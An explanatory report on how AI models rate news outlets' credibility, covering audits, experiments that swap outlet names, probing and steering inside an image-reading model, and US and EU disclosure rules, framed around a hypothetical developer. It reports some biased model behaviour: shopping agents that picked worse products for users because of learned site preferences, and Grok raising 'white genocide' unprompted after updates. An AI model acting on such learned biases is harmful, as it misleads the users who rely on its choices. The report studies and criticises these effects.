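The most direct evidence of inheritance comes from Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*. They asked three models to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets and briefly explain their ratings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a company that rates outlets' political lean, in 1.8% of its explanations. Llama 3.3 did so in 0.04%, and Mixtral never did.

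Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that two of the three models had expert ratings in their training data. That is very likely, but naming a rater doesn't show that a model learned that rater's verdict on an outlet or based its own rating on it. Mixtral named neither rater and still matched Media Bias/Fact Check slightly better than the other models did on American outlets. It may still have drawn on the raters' verdicts, since the prompt asked only for short reasons and a model can reproduce a verdict without being able to identify its source.

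They also compared the models' credibility ratings of the American outlets with a YouGov survey of how far Democrats, independents and Republicans trusted them. The figures are Spearman correlations:

| Ratings by | Media Bias/Fact Check | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
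| Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans, but so were Media Bias/Fact Check's. Wenzel Neves and colleagues argue that the models' apparent left-wing bias may come from their closeness to experts. On this account, a model could acquire a political tilt by adopting verdicts without processing them as political.

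There is something odd about the column for independents. Llama's ratings correlate at 0.81 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, which correlate at 0.77 with independents' trust. If a is the first correlation and b the second, the lowest possible correlation between Llama and independents is

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which is about 0.25. The reported figure is −0.05, so Llama cannot have used one and the same ranking in both comparisons.

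This is probably because the prompts used each rater's own scale. Llama seems to have ranked the outlets differently when asked about factual reporting on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale than when asked about trustworthiness on YouGov's. Labels such as "mostly factual" might have led it to reproduce Media Bias/Fact Check's verdicts, which would be further evidence that it inherited its judgments. But accuracy and trustworthiness are also somewhat different qualities, so the rankings could differ for that reason, or because of an error in the analysis. Asking about factual reporting in words that no rater uses would help distinguish these explanations.

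### Political lean

Most models rate right-leaning news sites more harshly, relative to left-leaning ones, than expert raters do. Yang and Menczer took 2,683 sites whose US audiences lean left or right and subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. By default, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by this measure. GPT-4 and o1-mini were the exceptions. The subtraction removes any bias the models share with the experts, so the extra tilt must come from something other than the experts' ratings.

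A single sentence in the prompt could also change the ratings. When Yang and Menczer assigned the nine models a Republican identity, all of them favoured right-leaning sites. With a Democratic identity, all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites. With an independent identity, five had no significant bias, and the models' ratings were closer to the experts' than with no assigned identity. The models evidently do more than look up a stored score. They may have learned what different groups think of an outlet and combined those views according to the prompt. That would be more consistent with learning an outlet's shared reputation than with inheriting a single verdict.

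Loru and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with homepages. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than those on the left or in the centre. To keep large groups from dominating, the researchers repeatedly sampled 40 outlets for each combination of political lean and NewsGuard verdict. They suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data, so models rate legitimate conservative journalism lower for using similar words. They did not test this, and post-training could also cause the asymmetry.

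In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) tested how six models from mid-2024 respond when a user mentions a plan involving a news outlet, rather than asking them to score the outlet, which most people don't do. Each outlet had 16 prompts, in which the user intended either to promote it on social media or to act against it. GPT-3.5 praised or criticised the user's plan 88% of the time, compared with 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

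Before accounting for reliability, Peterson found that the models were less encouraging about right-leaning outlets. Peterson then added reliability scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates outlets on both reliability and political lean. Reliability predicted praise in five of the six models, usually more strongly than politics did. A model's weaker enthusiasm for a partisan site may therefore reflect a judgment about the site's reliability. But if Ad Fontes rated conservative outlets unfairly low and the models shared that bias, the bias would look like concern for reliability in this analysis.

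The result also depends on who measures political lean. When Peterson replaced Ad Fontes's ratings of lean with AllSides's, lean became a stronger influence than reliability on Llama 3's ratings. The two sets of lean ratings correlate at 0.8, but AllSides puts three outlets, the Daily Signal, Newsmax and Mic, on the right, while Ad Fontes puts them on the left. Peterson thinks AllSides is correct about the first two and Ad Fontes about Mic, a site for millennials that a trade publication had called progressive.

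The Ad Fontes ratings came from a free copy of its 2019 data. The copy lists Newsmax as left-leaning, which is surprising enough to suggest that it may contain mistakes. A developer who trained a model on the same file would pass any mistakes on, so the model could inherit a judgment that nobody at Ad Fontes made.

### Where models and raters part ways

A model's disagreements with a rater can be more informative than its matches, because the model can't have copied from that rater a rating the rater never gave. Hernandes and Corsi asked GPT-4 to place 5,877 sites on a seven-step political scale using only their web addresses. GPT-4 left about two-thirds of them unclassified. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's but leaned slightly to the left.

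GPT-4 rated *The Economist* right of centre, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it as centrist and AllSides and Ad Fontes place it slightly to the left. When asked why, GPT-4 cited the magazine's support for free markets and acknowledged its liberal views on some social issues. However, a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached an answer.

GPT-4's agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check was weakest for the least popular quarter of sites (0.64), rose to 0.91 for the second most popular quarter, and fell to 0.77 for the most popular. Hernandes and Corsi suggest this is because the web contains too little about obscure sites and too many conflicting opinions about famous ones. It is less clear why agreement would be lower for famous sites if GPT-4 had mainly memorised the rater's pages. But Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of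 models' credibility ratings, so this pattern may apply only to ratings of political lean.

The *Daily Mail*, one of the best-known newspapers on the web, is another exception. *Brand-as-Memory* reports that Qwen2.5-VL, one of the image-reading models it tested, leaned towards calling the *Mail* credible and rated it above the *Daily Mirror*. But Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Mail* low and the *Mirror* higher, and Wikipedia's editors prohibit most uses of the *Mail* as a source.

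These departures make it unlikely that models just store a rater's list. For well-known outlets, a shared reputation explains more of the evidence, including the close agreement between models and the effect of party identities. Raters' verdicts probably contribute to that reputation, since GPT-OSS sometimes names the raters, but none of the audits can measure how much.

All the models in these audits are old as of December 2026. The ones Yang and Menczer tested date from 2024, and even GPT-OSS, among the newest to rate outlets, is from 2025. *Brand-as-Memory* appeared in July 2026 but also tested older models. There does not seem to be a published audit of how the leading models of late 2026 rate outlets.

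It is hard to predict what such an audit would find. GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts was 0.50, the same as the average for the nine later models, which suggests that models can become more capable without agreeing more closely with experts. However, *Brand-as-Memory* found that the larger of its seven image-reading models ranked news brands more like people do.

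## Experiments that change only the outlet's name

An audit can show that a model gives the *Harbor Ledger* a low rating, but not whether that rating affects anything else the model does. To find out, researchers show a model the same article under two outlets' names and compare its answers. Since only the name changes, any consistent difference must come from it.

Ordinary use of a chatbot can't show whether an outlet's name affects the model's choice, because the text changes along with the outlet. If a chatbot picks a Reuters story over one from the *Ledger*, the Reuters story may be better written. Models also tend to favour an item because of its position in a list, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders.

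A model can be right to answer differently when only the outlet's name changes. Suppose one paper's stories about bridge closures are right 95% of the time and the *Ledger*'s are right 60% of the time. A reader who can't visit the bridge should trust the same story more in the first paper. The gap in log-odds should be ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.60/0.40), or about 2.5. Swapping the names measures the size of a model's source prior, but judging whether that prior is too large requires the outlets' accuracy records.

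### Twelve models as news editors

Khan, Amani and colleagues tested twelve models from six developers for *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust* (February 2026). Most of the models were small, and the best known were GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

In the direct test, the researchers gave a model two outlets' names and asked it to rank them by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, they told the model to act as a news editor and choose between two short articles on the same subject, such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. ChatGPT had written both articles, so neither came from a real outlet. The researchers attached different outlets' names to the articles and counted how often the model chose each outlet:

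preference percentage = times chosen / times compared

A model that ignored the names would choose every outlet about 50% of the time. The larger models' choices were furthest from 50%, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

The preferences depended on whether a model recognised the name. GPT-4.1 nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its usual name, but only 53% when it appeared as @apfactcheck, its handle on X.

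### How much of the left lean comes from names

Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, which publishes coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. (Their appendix gives 3,855 as the number of articles, which would mean only 1,285 events.) The model saw three articles about an event and had to choose the one that best met journalistic standards. The researchers ran the test with the sources' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles.

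Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the names. When a right-leaning outlet's article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one, the models still tended to choose it. Much of what looks like a preference for left-leaning content is therefore a preference for certain outlets. The researchers describe the effect of the names as adding to an existing skew against right-leaning articles, so the names don't explain all of it. An earlier study of political bias in the citations that models generate, by Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Media Source Matters More Than Content*.

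It is less clear that the preference for these outlets is political. An outlet's name also carries a reputation for accuracy, and in Peterson's study that reputation usually predicted the models' praise better than politics did. The right-leaning outlets in the controlled tests included Newsmax, Breitbart and *The Epoch Times*, while the left-leaning ones included the *New York Times* and the Associated Press. A better test of political bias would swap names between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equally good records.

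### Stated and revealed preferences

The models' preferences looked much stronger when Khan and colleagues asked them about outlets directly than when the models chose between articles. The table gives the standard deviation of the preference percentages, which would be 0 if a model chose every outlet equally often.

| Model | Asked about outlets | Choosing articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
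| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

Part of this gap probably comes from the experiment's design. If a model ranked the outlets in a strict order and always chose the higher one, the percentages would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. Several models reached that maximum in the direct test. But the researchers had turned off randomness in the models' answers, so a model with only a slight preference for Reuters would name it every time. When a model chooses between articles, differences in wording can outweigh a slight preference for an outlet.

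Changes in the order of preference are more informative. The rankings from the two tests agreed closely for some models and poorly for others. When GPT-4.1 mini saw only the sources' follower counts on X, it seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly but sources with more followers when choosing articles.

*Whose Facts Win*, which used invented sources, made 195 comparisons between models' stated preferences and their behaviour, across 13 models. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it was the opposite. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences (0.77, where 1 means identical rankings) than in their behaviour (0.59). Audits that ask models to rate outlets may therefore overstate how similarly the models treat those outlets in practice.

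Even a real preference for certain sources may be easy to outweigh. *Whose Facts Win* also found that repeating a less trusted source's claim could be enough to make models switch to it.

### Screenshots with a different masthead

In *Brand-as-Memory*, published in July 2026, Liao and Cao tested models that can read images. They wrote six neutral articles on subjects such as a reservoir and a railway, and turned them into pictures of news pages under the mastheads of eight real outlets. They then asked the models, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and told them to answer yes or no.

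Before a model produces a word, it gives every possible word a score. Liao and Cao used the scores for the two permitted answers:

credibility = score for "Yes" − score for "No"

This difference equals the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", so it converts to a probability:

probability of "Yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−credibility))

Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged +6.32 for the *New York Times*, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.0018), or 99.8%. For the *National Enquirer*, an American supermarket tabloid, it averaged −4.59, which gives 1 / (1 + 98.5), or 1.0%.

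| Masthead | Credibility (log-odds) | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +6.32 | 99.8% |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 99.7% |
| *Guardian* | +4.42 | 98.8% |
| BBC | +3.91 | 98.0% |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.48 | 81% |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.06 | 74% |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 | 34% |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 | 1.0% |

The model was answering a question about the outlet, not estimating the chance that a story was true, so the gap of 10.91 between top and bottom is not a literal measure of accuracy. As one, it would be enormous, since even a newspaper that was right 999 times in 1,000 would deserve a lead of only 6.9 over one that was right half the time. The size of the gap also depends on how the question is worded. With four other wordings it ranged from 3.3 to 4.6, and for two of those the order of the outlets was only loosely similar.

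The four respected outlets always appeared in a broadsheet layout and the other four in a tabloid layout, so comparisons between the two groups changed the layout as well as the masthead. Layout probably had a small effect. With a generic masthead, the broadsheet design scored 0.76 higher than the tabloid design, whereas the respected outlets averaged 5.79 higher than the others. The ordering was also nearly the same on screenshots of seven real news sites.

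The model's scores correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model makes fine distinctions between outlets, because a model that could only tell the four respected outlets from the four tabloids, and ordered each group at random, would average 0.76.

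Among the four tabloids, the model's ranking correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at only 0.2. Media Bias/Fact Check puts *The Sun* first and the *Daily Mail* third, and the model swapped them. Liao and Cao consider the model's placement of the *Mail* the clearest error. But the model's ranking of all eight outlets exactly matched what they call the human order, so the model may have learned the papers' general reputations.

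### The masthead against the evidence

Liao and Cao also made two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and used sensational language. The table gives the average credibility score for each combination.

| | Well-sourced version | Poorly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Respected masthead | +4.87 | +1.58 |
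| Disreputable masthead | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Changing the outlet's name moved the score by about 5.8, which was 1.8 times the shift of about 3.3 from changing the evidence. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 83% for a poorly sourced article under a respected outlet's name and 27% for a well-sourced article under a disreputable one.

When Liao and Cao asked the model whether an article cited specific named sources or records, its answers depended on the text and barely on the outlet's name. The model detected the difference in sourcing but gave it less weight when judging credibility.

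However, the credibility question was about the news source. One article, good or bad, doesn't settle whether an outlet like the *National Enquirer* or the *New York Times* is trustworthy, so a model that relied on the outlet's name was partly answering the question as written. Asking whether the article's main claim was true would have been a fairer test of how the name affects the model's weighing of evidence.

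The masthead outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models tested. The web address in a picture of a browser bar also outweighed the evidence in four of the seven, in a test that compared nytimes.com with infowars.com. A famous journalist's byline had little effect in most models, so those models weren't responding to every sign of authority.

Vaguer labels also have little effect in text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) told models that a statement came from "a person" or from a language model, which changed their agreement with it by less than 1% on average. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues biased people's judgments of fallacies more than they biased models' judgments.

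### Finding and steering the judgment

Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes its input in 28 steps, called layers. Liao and Cao looked for the layers that produce the judgment. They began with linear probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a model's internal activity at one layer to see whether that activity contains particular information.

A probe for whether an outlet was respected or disreputable worked perfectly at every layer, including the first, but it could succeed just by recognising the eight names. Liao and Cao therefore had the probe predict the credibility score of an outlet it had not been fitted to. It did best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in the scores.

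A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests for use by copying the internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes too. Liao and Cao copied activity from an article under the *Daily Mail*'s masthead into a run on the same article under the *Enquirer*'s, and calculated

transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) / (*Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

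The patch had almost no effect at layer 18, where the transfer was 0.05. The transfer rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. Given the two outlets' average scores, a transfer of 0.85 would raise the *Enquirer*'s score from −4.59 to about +0.6, changing the answer from no to yes. InternVL3-8B, a model from another developer, showed a similar jump about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

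Liao and Cao conclude that the judgment forms at layers 19 to 21. But they patched only the last position in the input, where the model produces its answer. The model could have formed the judgment in an earlier layer, at the position of the masthead, and moved it to the last position at layer 19.

Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. Liao and Cao used a pattern that was active for the *Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Mirror*, and added it when the model processed pages with respected mastheads. Among poorly sourced articles, the lead of respected mastheads over disreputable ones fell by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44, and the chance of "Yes" under a respected masthead fell from 83% to 32%. The pattern also worked, though less strongly, on outlets that had not been used to find it. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on something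 like a general scale of outlet credibility.

Steering mainly made respected outlets seem less respectable to the model. The result isn't evidence that steering made the model rely more on the articles, because the model kept only 75% of its sensitivity to evidence. Its score for well-sourced articles under respected outlets' names must therefore have fallen by roughly 3, more than its score for poorly sourced ones did.

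### Newer models

No one seems to have published a test that swaps news outlets' names on the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models in October, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers, and an item's source was the site it came from.

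Song and colleagues swapped the sources of two items that met the same requirements, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a site the model preferred than when it seemed to come from one it avoided. The difference was 38.5 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger source preferences than older ones. However, a preference for a retailer such as Walmart may work differently from one for a news outlet such as Reuters.

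These preferences affected which items users would get. When one item met one requirement fewer than another, the models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time if it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site they avoided. With the sites the other way round, they chose the worse item 2% of the time. (Both figures leave out cases where a model chose both items or neither.)

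In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped sources' ratings instead of their names. They gave models a claim, some evidence, each source's name and a label of high or low reliability, based partly on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They then swapped the high and low labels and changed nothing else. This changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts by Qwen3 models, and up to half of those by a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking.

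Most of the changes were between a verdict and "not enough information", which may be reasonable when a source's rating drops. But some answers switched between "supports" and "refutes", even though the text of the evidence was the same. A rating in the prompt can clearly change a model's answer, but that is different from a verdict the model inherited from training.

### Telling a model to ignore the source

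Developers might hope to solve the problem with an instruction. The results so far are mixed.

| Study | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Don't be swayed by preconceptions about news sources | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference for the left and centre |
| Liao and Cao | Weigh only the article's evidence and ignore the outlet | Lead of respected mastheads fell by 89% |
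| Song and colleagues | A shop's web address has no relation to the price | Choice of the preferred shop changed by 1.3 points or less |
| Song and colleagues | The less favoured shop is usually cheap | Choice of the preferred shop fell by 7 to 23 points |
| Su and colleagues | Let reliability labels affect confidence but not the verdict | Label swaps changed verdicts more often in 14 of 15 comparisons |

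The instruction that failed for Khan and colleagues is similar to the one that worked for Liao and Cao, so the tasks may matter more than the wording. Liao and Cao wrote articles that differed sharply in sourcing, which gave the model an obvious basis for judgment other than the outlet's name. Khan and colleagues used three published articles about the same event, which may have differed too little in quality for the models to judge them by that instead of by name. The two studies also used different models.

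Su and colleagues' prompt also advised models not to commit to a verdict when all the evidence came from low-reliability sources. Most of the extra changes were shifts to no verdict in such cases, so the result is less bad than it looks.

Song and colleagues' two results suggest that giving a model a new claim about a source changes its preference more than asking it to disregard an association it already has. But to supply that claim, a developer has to know which source the model disfavours and why. Adding the missing price to both products also weakened the preference, so the models had partly been using the shop's name to guess the price.

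### Where the preferences come from

The studies by Khan and colleagues and by Liao and Cao show that some models have strong source priors and that these change their answers. Neither shows that an outside rater's verdict caused those priors. Khan and colleagues say they did not determine the cause, which could lie in pretraining or post-training. Swapping the outlet's name shows how a model responds to the name, but the result would look the same whether the prior came from a rating, the outlet's general reputation or its own articles.

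They searched ten corpora for the phrase "journalistic standards" but didn't find the cause there either. Fox News appeared in many documents containing the phrase, but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. These counts are a poor measure of reputation because a document that accuses Fox News of violating journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it.

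Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B share the same pretraining, but in the study the spread of their preferences when choosing articles was 19.0 for the first and 4.1 for the second. This comparison shows that post-training can greatly strengthen or weaken a source preference, wherever that preference began.

Song and colleagues deliberately created a preference by inventing pairs of shops and training three models on 5,000 choices between two products, rewarding the choice that better met the customer's request. In one version, the better product came from a particular shop 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the shop had supplied the better product 20% of the time, the models chose it 25% to 29% of the time. The same method reversed the models' existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy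 and AliExpress.

Nobody had rated the shops or rewarded the models for choosing one. If news works the same way, a developer who rewarded accurate answers could give a model a preference for the outlets that usually supplied them, without any outside rater. A model could also inherit a rater's verdicts this way. If a developer used fact-checkers' verdicts to decide which answers to reward, and most of the rejected answers relied on the *Ledger*, the model might learn to avoid the *Ledger* even when its story was right.

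## What disclosure rules require of developers

Suppose a company called Larkfield deliberately gives its model such preferences. It licenses a news rater's reliability scores and removes every site that scores below 60 from its pretraining data, including the *Harbor Ledger*, which scores 45. In post-training, it rewards the model for rejecting claims that fact-checkers have rated false. It sells the chatbot to the public in the United States and the European Union, and to a US federal agency.

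Outsiders who swapped outlets' names in their prompts might discover that the chatbot treats the *Ledger* as unreliable, but only Larkfield would know why. Whether Larkfield has to disclose the reason depends on where it sells the chatbot, who buys it and what it has promised in its advertising.

### The FTC's theory of deception

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had earlier investigated NewsGuard, proposed a policy (91 Fed. Reg. 41,638) on when AI companies deceive their customers, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to the FTC, a December 2025 executive order had told the agency to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, and the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal.

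Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision.

The FTC argues that companies use slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" to tell consumers that an AI system is meant to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers rely on this and seldom check the answers. A company therefore probably deceives them if it designs a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective" (quoted in ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting*, 2026) and doesn't tell them. This holds whether the company is pursuing an ideology, responding to public pressure or trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions.

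The FTC makes some exceptions. It accepts that users expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, and it treats hallucinations (answers a model makes up) as a limit of the technology. It also exempts cybersecurity restrictions and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it is doing. The FTC says in its opening paragraph, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the company must make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those consumers requested or would expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) says a sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough. The further a design departs from what users expect, the more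 prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

### Whether Larkfield is steering

Larkfield would say that its filter serves accuracy, so there is no other objective to disclose. That is a good defence if the filter works. Suppose it prevents 30 false answers in every 1,000 questions about local news but also excludes 10 true stories that only low-scoring sites reported. The chatbot is more accurate overall, but a user who asks about one of those 10 stories gets a worse answer. "A worse output" could mean less accurate answers overall or a worse answer to a single question.

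"Accuracy" is ambiguous too. In *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, Zweifel-Keegan points out that it might mean fidelity to the training data, even if the data are skewed, or it might require data that reflect reality. Larkfield meets the first standard, since its model can faithfully reflect a filtered corpus. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the rater was right about the *Ledger*.

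The FTC might also regard the scores themselves as ideological. Its order on the Omnicom merger already treats views on journalistic standards as a kind of political or ideological viewpoint. In February 2026, the agency also warned Apple News that the app's selection of news could deceive users. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* calls this argument very similar to the one about AI, and the FTC could extend it to how a developer picks training data.

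The fact-check labels raise a milder version of the same question. Rewarding a model for rejecting a forged quotation improves accuracy, but rewarding it for rejecting a contested claim about the effects of a tax cut might not, even if both are labeled "false".

Larkfield's safest course would be to put a notice next to the chatbot's answers about news: "We did not train this model on sites that our ratings supplier scores below 60." That tells users exactly what Larkfield did, but it might not satisfy the FTC, because it doesn't say that Larkfield put anything ahead of accuracy, and Larkfield doesn't believe that it did.

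### Whether an absorbed verdict counts

Suppose Larkfield had used no filter and no labels, and its model had learned from ordinary web pages to treat the *Ledger* as unreliable. This probably isn't steering in the FTC's sense, because the FTC's theory concerns objectives that a company designs into a system, and nobody at Larkfield chose this one. The judgment is a by-product of training, like a hallucination, though it isn't one. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, says the proposal overlooks something significant because it focuses on intentional manipulation.

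Larkfield's advertising could still violate Section 5, which doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive. If Larkfield claimed that its chatbot treats all news outlets alike, and a name-swapping test showed otherwise, the claim would be false whether Larkfield had built in the preference or absorbed it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, would limit the FTC to checkable matters of this kind, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or avoided the data it was supposed to.

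The harder case is a developer that makes no such claim, audits its model, finds the preference and leaves it in place. The FTC could argue that this has become a design choice. If so, a developer that never ran the audit would be in a safer legal position than one that did, which would give developers a reason not to audit. In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), the law firm Steptoe advises companies to keep records of their decisions about steering, but a company can only record decisions it knows it has made.

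### The objections

Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), want the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that choosing what a model trains on is editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects. They compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to aim at the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological objective must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

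In 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the FTC could not do so "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) cites this refusal and notes that encyclopedias promised impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles for bias. It also cites a footnote in which the FTC concedes that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw".

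EFF and its co-signatories accept that the government can sometimes require a company to disclose plain facts about a product. They object to making a company describe its own values as being at odds with accuracy. The FTC's proposal comes closer to requiring a confession such as "We put ideology ahead of accuracy" than to requiring disclosure of a plain fact such as Larkfield's cut-off of 60.

They also say the FTC has no evidence of what consumers expect. It cites no survey, and the slogans it quotes differ. Grok's maker advertises "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic advertises a model trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Sayyed, who supports parts of the proposal, similarly argues that the FTC's figure that consumers accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them shows that they rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about the training. People might well expect a developer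 to leave out sites with a record of publishing falsehoods, in which case Larkfield's choice would not surprise them.

ZwillGen, a law firm, goes further and argues that there is no neutral model to steer away from, since every model results from its developer's choices. That is true, and it is a problem for any general rule against bias. But it doesn't excuse a false statement about a particular choice, such as whether Larkfield used the scores.

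The fairness objection may matter most in practice. EFF and its co-signatories point out that the federal government took no action against xAI when updates made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations or praise Elon Musk effusively, though both look like steering. They expect the FTC instead to go after Anthropic, which President Trump has called a "radical left" company. Sayyed notes that the proposal's examples all concern objectives such as "equity". A developer in Larkfield's position might therefore drop its filter to avoid attention, whether or not the filter made answers more accurate.

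### The proposal's status

The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version or published a revised one by early December. By autumn the agency had turned to AI agents and, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls and data handling.

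Even a final statement would not bind anyone. It would set out how the FTC reads Section 5, and the FTC would still have to persuade a court in an actual case. EFF and its co-signatories cite a 2010 precedent in which a federal appeals court threw out an order against Comcast because the Federal Communications Commission had based it partly on a policy statement. For now, the proposal does not require Larkfield to disclose its filter or its labels, though existing law forbids it to lie about them.

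### Selling to the US government

Larkfield's federal customer must follow firmer rules. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

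The word "intentionally" exempts absorbed verdicts here too. To apply the rule to Larkfield's filter, the agency would have to decide whether a reliability score is an ideological judgment, which is what NewsGuard and its critics disagree about. If it is, Larkfield can still comply by disclosing the filter.

The order lets vendors meet this requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. EFF and its co-signatories favour making companies publish these prompts and say this would address the core of the FTC's concern about steering. Publishing the full prompt of a chatbot like Larkfield's would not reveal the rater's role, because the filter and the labels affected the model's weights before anyone wrote the prompt.

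The White House budget office set out the details in December 2025, in a memo by its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. At a minimum, agencies have to obtain four things from a vendor:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the vendor trained and tested the model
- guidance for users
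- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Larkfield's card could describe its pretraining data as "filtered for quality" without mentioning a rater. An agency that wants more can ask about pretraining and post-training choices that affect how factual the answers are, about bias tests, and about changes other companies have made to the model. If its questions cover the filter and the labels, Larkfield has to explain them, but only to the agency. The memo discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

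Vendors also have to measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) criticises the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Larkfield could test its chatbot on questions about abortion and taxes, find it balanced, and never test how it treats the *Ledger*.

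Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office acts to keep it, as Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* records.

### The EU's public summary

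The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 covers pretraining and post-training, but not documents that a chatbot only retrieves while answering.

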